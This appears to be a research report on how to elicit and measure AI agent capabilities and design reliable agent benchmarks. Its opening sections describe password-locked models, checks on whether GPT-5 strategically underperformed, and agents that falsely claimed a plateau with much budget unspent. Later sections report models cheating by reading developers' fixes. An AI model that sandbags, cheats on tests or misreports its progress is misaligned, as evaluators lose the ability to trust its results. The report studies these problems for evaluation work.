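Another check uses a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password apply their usual procedure and measure how much of the hidden ability they recover. This gives a rough estimate of e. The estimate may not carry over to ordinary models, whose abilities could be easier or harder to bring out than one hidden on purpose.

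A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to avoid restrictions on its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's check for this in GPT-5 before release. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements might be misleading. Both checks are useful but incomplete, because the first works only if the written reasoning would reveal such a strategy, and the second relies on OpenAI's own answers.

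### Agents that stop too early

An agent's budget can be too small, but an agent may also stop with most of a large budget unspent. An experiment from June 2026 measured this early stopping on a task with no obvious finishing point. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to follow in writing poems. Another instance of Opus 4.6 judged the poems by criteria hidden from the agent. The agent had to infer what the judge liked from a limited number of judgements, with limits ranging from 100 to 10,000. It was scored on its final instructions.

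The agents requested more judgements when they were allowed more, but used a smaller share of their allowance. The researchers tried several changes to the prompt and scaffold, with five different judges and repeated runs.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent that near-perfect instructions exist | higher scores without more judgements |
| Answering every submission with a demand to work harder | in 13 of 15 runs, the agent claimed to have reached a plateau and stopped requesting judgements |
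| Withholding the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its allowance | the agent had old instructions judged again in large batches, with little benefit |
| Starting a fresh agent after each submission, with its predecessor's files and a summary | among the highest scores |
| Condensing the record every 40,000 tokens | among the highest scores |

In the 13 runs where the agent claimed to have reached a plateau, it had on average more than half of its allowance left. Combining fresh starts with the improved prompt roughly doubled the score at every allowance, so the agents had not reached the model's limit. With GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.6, adding only the statement that the task was learnable raised the normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412.

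Extra reasoning probably accounts for part of the doubling. With an allowance of 1,000 judgements, the agents used nearly all of them with or without fresh starts and condensed records, but adding these still raised the scores. The runs with these additions used about 2.4 times as many tokens as runs with the improved prompt alone, so the agents did more analysis per judgement. The gain might be smaller at equal token budgets.

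The sentence about near-perfect instructions also revealed to the agent that a score of about 9 on the judge's scale was achievable and that 4 was far from the best. A person who sets a routine task often knows what score is achievable, but someone working on an open research problem does not. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, which isn't enough to support the researchers' broader view that agents fall short of their abilities by default.

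### Conclusions about AI from older models

Academic papers often draw conclusions about AI in general from a model that others have already overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested a named language model in medicine, law, coding, education, science or another applied field. A language model extracted the details from the abstracts, and from the full text where available (4,766 papers).

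To measure the lag, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150:

gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper

The gap had a median of 10.45 points and grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The median gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may choose models more carefully, but the larger figure would also be inflated if tests took place earlier than assumed. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its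 size.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this a "publication elicitation gap", but ECI captures only the choice of model. A paper that tests the best available model with a poor prompt and no tools therefore has a gap of zero. For conditions such as prompts and tools, they could check only what the papers disclosed. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning setting, 21.2% reported whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general.

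The audit also gives an illustration in which nine shortfalls, such as missing tools, multiply to leave about 12% of the best available performance. This figure deserves little weight because, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, the factors can interact and four of them also involve a change of model. The scaffold factor, 0.53, comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference between the models accounts for some of the loss.

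The researchers also did not rerun any of the papers' tests. Only a new test can show whether a failure seen in an old model in 2024 persists in today's best models.

### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

Elicitation also affects forecasts, because a trend fitted to results from weak setups predicts how future models will score with weak setups. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore made two forecasts in February 2025. They fitted a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena bases its ratings on users' votes on models' answers.

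The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

The forecasts for early 2026 were about 55% with low elicitation and 85% to 87% with high elicitation. According to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, averaged 80.8% over 25 trials with maximum reasoning. That is four to six points below the high-elicitation forecast and about 26 points above the low-elicitation one.

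The high forecast was fairly accurate but slightly optimistic, possibly because its curve could rise to 100%. Scores will level off below that if some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty or practically impossible. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested failed the same 100 of the 500 tasks, which is consistent with such a ceiling but does not prove one.

The 80.8% score does not refute the low-elicitation forecast, which was for the simple scaffold. A fair test would run an early-2026 model on that scaffold under the same limits, but no such result appears to be public. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. An evaluator who mistook the low-elicitation trend for the models' full ability would have expected that score 22 months later than the high-elicitation forecast.

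Even the best public result is only a lower bound on capability. The two January 2026 forecasts for Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, were 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attributed the small difference to how little work had gone into elicitation on that benchmark. They expected a score of 90% around December 2026 with high elicitation. GPT-5.5, available by May, solved 91.5% of the challenges in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, for less than $0.80 per attempt. This was within the forecast's wide 95% interval but well before its central date.

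### Fewer failures, and harder ones to interpret

As models improve, their remaining failures become weaker evidence that a capability is missing, because broken tasks make up a larger share of those failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken in a way that makes them impossible to pass. A model that solves 60% of the sound tasks fails 43 of every 100 tasks, including the five broken ones. A model that solves 97% of the sound tasks fails about eight, including the same five.

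METR ran short of hard tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks used to measure its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By March, Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated. Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as "harder to measure" in the title of their November 2026 update.

Longer tasks produce some of the failures that shorter ones no longer do, but failures on tasks that require judgement are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's new tests. Like the models' failure to design useful AI evaluations, this could reflect a real limit, since developers can most easily train models on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics. But people have to review the answers, which limits how many prompts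 and scaffolds evaluators can try. A failure on such a task is therefore weaker evidence of a missing capability than a failure on a coding task that evaluators have run in hundreds of configurations.

### Successes that do not prove the ability

Successes can mislead too, if a model can pass without the ability that the task is meant to test. Let f be the chance of this. After a pass, the evaluator's probability becomes:

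P(ability | pass) = πe / (πe + (1 − π)f)

If π and e are both 50%, a pass raises the probability that the capability is present to 91% when f is 5%, but only to 67% when f is 25%.

Leaked answers, weak graders and scaffolds that contain part of the solution all raise f. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often read the developers' fix on SWE-Bench Pro. Signs of a memorized answer include long passages copied word for word and a complete program that works on the first try when even experts would need to debug. Tuning the agent on the test tasks has a similar effect, which is why the 2024 method keeps development and test tasks separate. If the agent does much better on the development tasks, the evaluators may have overfitted it to those tasks.

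A run in which the model cheats is poor evidence of what it can do, because nobody knows how the run would otherwise have ended. The same is true of a run that hits a token limit. METR found many runs with cheating when it tested GPT-5. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures assumes that it could not have done the work honestly. Evaluators can fix this by blocking the shortcut and running the task again, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed the project histories.

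### How much elicitation is enough?

Elicitation has no natural end because someone can always try another prompt. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. Such unequal effort can distort comparisons between models even when every score is a valid lower bound on capability.

For a safety evaluation, the effort should match what a plausible attacker could do, with an allowance for later improvements. Pimpale and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest how large that allowance might be. Moving from the simple scaffold to the best public one added 1.2 to the model's score on the log-odds scale. The same gain would raise a score on a set of attack tasks from 5% to 15%, or from 20% to 46%. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at 50%, a model that scored 5% would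 still be well below that threshold after the gain, but one that scored 20% would be close to it.

That allowance may be too large for current models in good general-purpose scaffolds, because METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex showed no clear gain from those products. It may be too small for a kind of task that nobody has yet worked hard on, as was the case with Cybench in early 2025. More elicitation is worthwhile as long as a realistic improvement could still change the decision, so a model that already exceeds the danger threshold needs no more, while one that barely misses it needs much more.

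The margin for underestimated capability should be widest when a model's weights are published, because outsiders can keep retraining the model for years. By contrast, a company that offers a model only through its own service can still correct an underestimate.

To judge an agent for ordinary use, testers should put as much work into setting it up as the user will. A firm that will install a coding agent with default settings should test it with those settings. If the firm can spare an engineer for a week to improve the agent, the engineer should do that work before the test.

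Confusing these purposes can make benchmark results and everyday experience seem contradictory. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

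The comparison is a good reason not to plan a company's work around benchmark horizons, but it is weaker evidence about capability. The benchmark-based figures are extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured by METR for those models. Real tasks are also messier, with unclear instructions and background knowledge that the agent may lack. Better instructions would prevent some failures on these tasks, but others would persist under any setup. Telling them apart would require rerunning the same workplace tasks with more careful elicitation.

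## How should an evaluation be designed so that these effects can be told apart?

Evaluators have the budget for only some of the possible runs. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps them calculate which runs they need for the kind of conclusion they want to draw. Suppose one examiner marks several essays by each student. The ranking of the students stays the same if the examiner is equally harsh on everyone, but it is distorted if the examiner likes one student's style. Adding a second examiner helps, but setting more essays doesn't, because the first examiner will like that student's style in those too. In agent benchmarks, models correspond to students, tasks to essays, and scaffolds to examiners.

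### How reliable is a ranking of models?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, applies the theory to agents. If every model attempts the same n_t tasks in the same n_s scaffolds, the reliability of the resulting ranking is:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / n_t + V_model×scaffold / n_s + V_rest / (n_t × n_s))

Each V is a variance on the log-odds scale.

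| Term | What it measures | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| V_model | differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds | nothing, since this is what the evaluator wants to measure |
| V_model×task | models doing better or worse on particular tasks than their general ability predicts | more tasks |
| V_model×scaffold | scaffolds suiting some models better than others | more scaffolds |
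| V_rest | luck, and effects peculiar to one combination of model, task and scaffold | more tasks or more scaffolds |

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the measured abilities and those the evaluator would find with unlimited tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. The formula leaves out a task's general difficulty and a scaffold's general quality because these raise or lower every model's score equally.

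The paper's pooled estimates imply that, on a typical benchmark in its data, the variance is roughly 0.88 for models, 0.77 for model-task combinations, 0.43 for model-scaffold combinations, and 3.29 for the rest. The table shows the resulting reliability.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
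| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.84 |

Using ten times as many tasks adds only 0.02, because more tasks do not reduce the 0.43 for model-scaffold mismatch. Splitting the original 100 runs between two scaffolds adds 0.12. The 0.43 is very uncertain, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Results from 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 results from HAL's nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They used another 13 benchmarks, from Harbor-Index, only to check their pooled analysis. The table gives the reliabilities for HAL.

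| Benchmark | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
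| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Agent rankings are more reliable than model rankings because they also measure the quality of the scaffold and how well it suits the model. Using unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

Some of the low figures reflect missing data more than real reversals between scaffolds, because on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one scaffold. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 model-scaffold combinations, so only two models ran in both. On USACO, only one did. With so little overlap, the statistical prior largely determines how much variation the analysis attributes to models and how much to mismatch.

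Online-Mind2Web gives better evidence that changing the scaffold changes how models rank, since ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two scaffolds agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. Their estimate is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, though the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

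Ranking models on agentic work in general adds another source of error, because a model may be especially good at one benchmark. Only using more benchmarks reduces this error. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from nine, with the same total number of tasks. Running 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

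As a check, they compared their estimates of model ability with results on four outside benchmarks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. The difference was in the same direction on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models. Pooling also produces a broader ranking than many evaluators need. A company choosing a coding agent, for example, has no reason to include web browsing.

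The analysis treats each effort level as a separate model, so its reliabilities do not show whether one model would still lead another at a different effort level. To rank models across effort levels, an evaluator would run every model at two or more levels and add V_model×effort / n_e to the denominator, where n_e is the number of effort levels.

### Why other analyses credit the model with more

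These results seem to conflict with Bulut's finding that the model accounts for 81% to 91% of the variance in ability when models and scaffolds are crossed, but much of the difference comes from the data. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench data, the variance is 2.40 for models and 0.10 for model-scaffold pairs. With unlimited tasks and one shared scaffold, the formula gives a reliability of 2.40 / 2.50, or 0.96.

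That figure is high because the models differ widely. If the standard deviation of their abilities were 0.3 instead of 1.55 and the pair variance stayed the same, the reliability would be only 0.47. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in their medical tests. On questions about long patient histories, scaffolds produced 0.64 times as much variance as models in a comparison of five models, and 1.45 times as much in a comparison of three of those five.

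HAL mixes general-purpose and specialised scaffolds, which probably also creates larger mismatches than those among the 18 scaffolds in Bulut's connected Terminal-Bench data, which all work in a command line.

Bulut's shares of variance include the scaffold's general quality, but this affects a ranking of models only if they run in different scaffolds. With Bulut's variances for all SWE-bench Verified runs (1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs), the reliability of a ranking with unlimited tasks would be 0.85 if all the models shared one scaffold and 0.53 if each ran in a different one. The scaffold variance is poorly determined, but the comparison shows why a common reference scaffold is valuable.

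### Stable rankings, unstable scores

A developer that adds safeguards once a model reaches 50% needs a reliable score, not just a reliable ranking. A weak scaffold that takes 15 points off every model doesn't change the ranking, but it can make a model that should reach 50% score below it. Hardy and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter measure of reliability that counts general task difficulty and scaffold quality as sources of error. It was lower than the reliability of the ranking on all nine HAL benchmarks, and near zero on several.

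In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found a similar contrast when testing whether fewer tasks could produce the same leaderboard. The method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. In the Rasch model, a task's information about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.01 at 1%.

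To simulate an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga selected tasks using results from all the other scaffolds, then ranked the agents that used the one left out. With the best selection method for each benchmark, rankings from the short and full tests had an average correlation of 0.92. Predictions of the full score were less accurate, with an R² of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. Across all the tests, the 30–70% filter was the best method overall. Random selection did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could give very poor results.

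The correlation of 0.92 means that a short test orders agents much as the full test does. Models may still change order when the scaffold changes, so the correlation is compatible with the low model reliabilities in HAL. It is also somewhat inflated, because the full score includes the short test's results.

The filter would remove tasks that could show the first signs of an ability that past agents lacked. Suppose a typical past agent has a 5% chance of solving a task. An agent that is three log-odds units stronger has a 51% chance, so the task would be highly informative about this agent, but the filter has removed it. The same agent solves about 95% of the tasks that typical past agents solve half the time, so those tasks measure its strength poorly.

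Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark occasionally and after large jumps in capability, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. But one agent's first success on a few very hard tasks would barely change a correlation across dozens of agents, so this threshold would not detect it. Ndzomga considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. A safety evaluator should keep the hardest tasks, which the filter removes, and run them more often.

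### Choosing tasks as the test proceeds

An adaptive test adjusts task difficulty to the agent instead of using a fixed range. After each result, Bulut's version updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate, so an agent that keeps succeeding gets harder tasks. Bulut simulated this with past SWE-bench Verified runs, using difficulties estimated from other runs.

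| Tasks attempted | Correlation with full test, adaptive | Correlation with full test, random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

After 25 adaptively chosen tasks, the predicted score differed from the score on the full task set by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The raw success rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points.

The correlation of 0.98 is high partly because the runs' full scores ranged from 0.4% to 79.2%, and even a rough test can separate agents that far apart. At best, 25 tasks give a standard error of 1 / √(25 × 0.25), or 0.4 log-odds, which is about four points of score. That is too imprecise to rank the leading SWE-bench Verified entries, since the top thirty span only 8.8 points.

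Adaptive testing can place a new agent on an existing scale using fewer tasks than a full benchmark run. It is less useful for separating the effects of difficulty, effort and scaffold, because each agent attempts different tasks and the method assumes that one ability score describes an agent's results on all of them. Separating those effects requires using the same tasks in every condition.

### A plan for 3,000 runs

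Suppose an evaluator wants to compare four models and can afford about 3,000 runs, which would cost $9,000 at $3 each. In HAL's data, the median cost per task ranged from $0.18 on USACO to $3.26 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but the most expensive agent cost $32 per task.

| Stage | Models | Scaffolds | Effort | Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4 | 3 | high | 10 for development | 1 | 120 |
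| Main comparison | 4 | 3 | high | 60 | 2 | 1,440 |
| Effort in the reference scaffold | 4 | 1 | low | 60 | 2 | 480 |
| Effort in another scaffold | 2 | 1 | low | 60 | 2 | 240 |
| Enforced token cap | 2 | 1 | high | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| Rare successes | 4 | 1 | high | 20 hardest | 8 | 640 |

The evaluator should test the models under consideration, preferably from more than one developer. Adding a much weaker model would raise the calculated reliability without making the leading candidates easier to tell apart.

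The evaluation should run all four models in each of three scaffolds. The reference scaffold should be simple, public and fixed at one version, like mini-SWE-agent or Terminus 2. The other two should be general-purpose scaffolds that handle memory and planning differently. A developer's own product that accepts only that developer's models can be an extra condition, but it cannot replace one of the three.

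**Tasks.** The 60 test tasks are split evenly into easy, medium and hard, based on how long they take people or how well other agents do on them. The test tasks should come from several benchmarks if the conclusion is to cover agentic work in general. The ten development tasks are for finding crashes, broken graders and settings that stop a model from working properly, and their results do not count.

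**Effort.** Running all four models at low and high effort in the reference scaffold shows how much each gains from more reasoning. Running two of them at low effort in a second scaffold as well shows whether that gain depends on the scaffold.

**Token caps.** Every run in the main comparison gets the largest cap the evaluator can afford, say 10 million tokens. The evaluator can then read the scores at 1 million and 3 million off a success-by-budget curve, without further runs. In the 80 extra runs, the evaluator tells the agent about a 1-million-token cap and enforces it, to check whether the agent behaves differently.

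**Repeats.** Luck on individual tasks can be measured only by repeating runs, so the plan includes two runs on each of 60 tasks. One run on each of 120 would give a better estimate of the average score, but every task needs a checked grader and an independent measure of difficulty. Luck matters more when successes are rare. In Wang and colleagues' study, run-to-run variation accounted for 18% of the variance in scores on average but 40% on the data workflows, where agents seldom succeeded. The plan therefore gives each model eight more attempts at the hardest tasks, in the scaffold where it did best. Only these new attempts should count towards its pass@8, because luck in the earlier runs affected which scaffold was chosen.

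With the variances from the first example, 60 tasks in three scaffolds give a reliability of 0.83 for ranking the models. The same number of runs on 180 tasks in one scaffold would give 0.66.

The plan is much weaker at detecting interactions, such as one model gaining more than another from the same change of scaffold. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the difference between the two models' gains would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The evaluator could detect a difference of 25 or 30 points but would usually miss one of 11 points, which is typical of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting an 11-point difference reliably would take over 300 tasks.

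### Smaller and larger designs

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the smallest valid design tests two models in each of two scaffolds, keeping the tasks, model settings and stopping rules the same throughout. With 60 tasks, this takes 240 runs. The design can reveal a large reversal in the models' ranking, but results from two scaffolds don't reliably predict results in a third.

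A leaderboard can cover 12 models and six scaffolds with 27 of the 72 possible combinations by running every model in the reference scaffold and three of those models in the other five scaffolds as well. The reference scaffold links the models because all 12 run in it, and the three models link the scaffolds because they run in all six. Bulut recommends both kinds of link. This design gives no direct evidence of how well the other nine models work with the other five scaffolds.

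*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, once per combination. Those 19,180 runs are enough to estimate average scores well, but without repeats they cannot separate luck from a scaffold's effect on a particular model's result on a particular task.

In any of these designs, the evaluator has to decide what belongs to the scaffold and what belongs to the test conditions. Wang and colleagues used the same tasks, model files, serving software, context window and one-hour time limit for every scaffold. They let each scaffold keep its own prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping, because these are part of what a user gets.

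When a comparison reveals a gap, switching off one part of a scaffold at a time can help explain it. Wang and colleagues did this with their own scaffold. When they turned off summaries of old turns, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points and GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 17. They limited the input to about 65,000 tokens per call for this test because, at the models' full context length, the commercial and open-source scaffolds needed summaries in only 2% to 5% of runs.

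### What to publish for each run

Ndzomga asks leaderboards to publish one plain file with a row for each agent and task, giving the result, model, scaffold and date. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) adds the scaffold's configuration, the task environment, the resource budget and the evaluation protocol. To separate all the effects in the plan, the file needs a row for every run, with the following details.

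| Record | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| exact model version and date | a provider may change a model without changing its name |
| scaffold version, prompts, tools and memory settings | an unrecorded update looks like a model-scaffold mismatch |
| reasoning effort | results at different levels are not interchangeable |
| limits on tokens, steps, time and spending, and whether the agent knew them | a low limit can look like low ability |
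| task, benchmark version and attempt number | readers can calculate pass@k and estimate difficulty |
| every submission, its result and any feedback | readers can score the first, last or best answer |
| how the run ended | a crash or a cut-off run is different from a wrong answer |
| tokens, steps and cost, and tokens used before the first correct answer | readers can draw success-by-budget curves |
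| grader version, manual corrections and signs of cheating | readers can recalculate the score under other rules |

How a run ended is especially informative. On two of Wang and colleagues' four groups of tasks, the share of runs that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds running the same model. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only two to six points, so much of the scaffold's effect on these tasks was on whether the agent gave an answer. Zhang and colleagues report a separate valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally with something the grader can score, right or wrong. They also include failed runs in their average token use and caution that a low average can mean runs ended too early.

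Summary tables should give an interval for each score and the number of times two models swap ranks between scaffolds. To calculate the intervals, Zhang and colleagues resample whole tasks and keep all the runs on a task together, so that repeated runs are not treated as independent tasks.

Evaluators should publish trajectories with the file where possible, since only trajectories show why a run failed. If the tasks are private, publishing trajectories could leak the answers into future training data. In that case, an evaluator can withhold the trajectories and still publish every row of the file.
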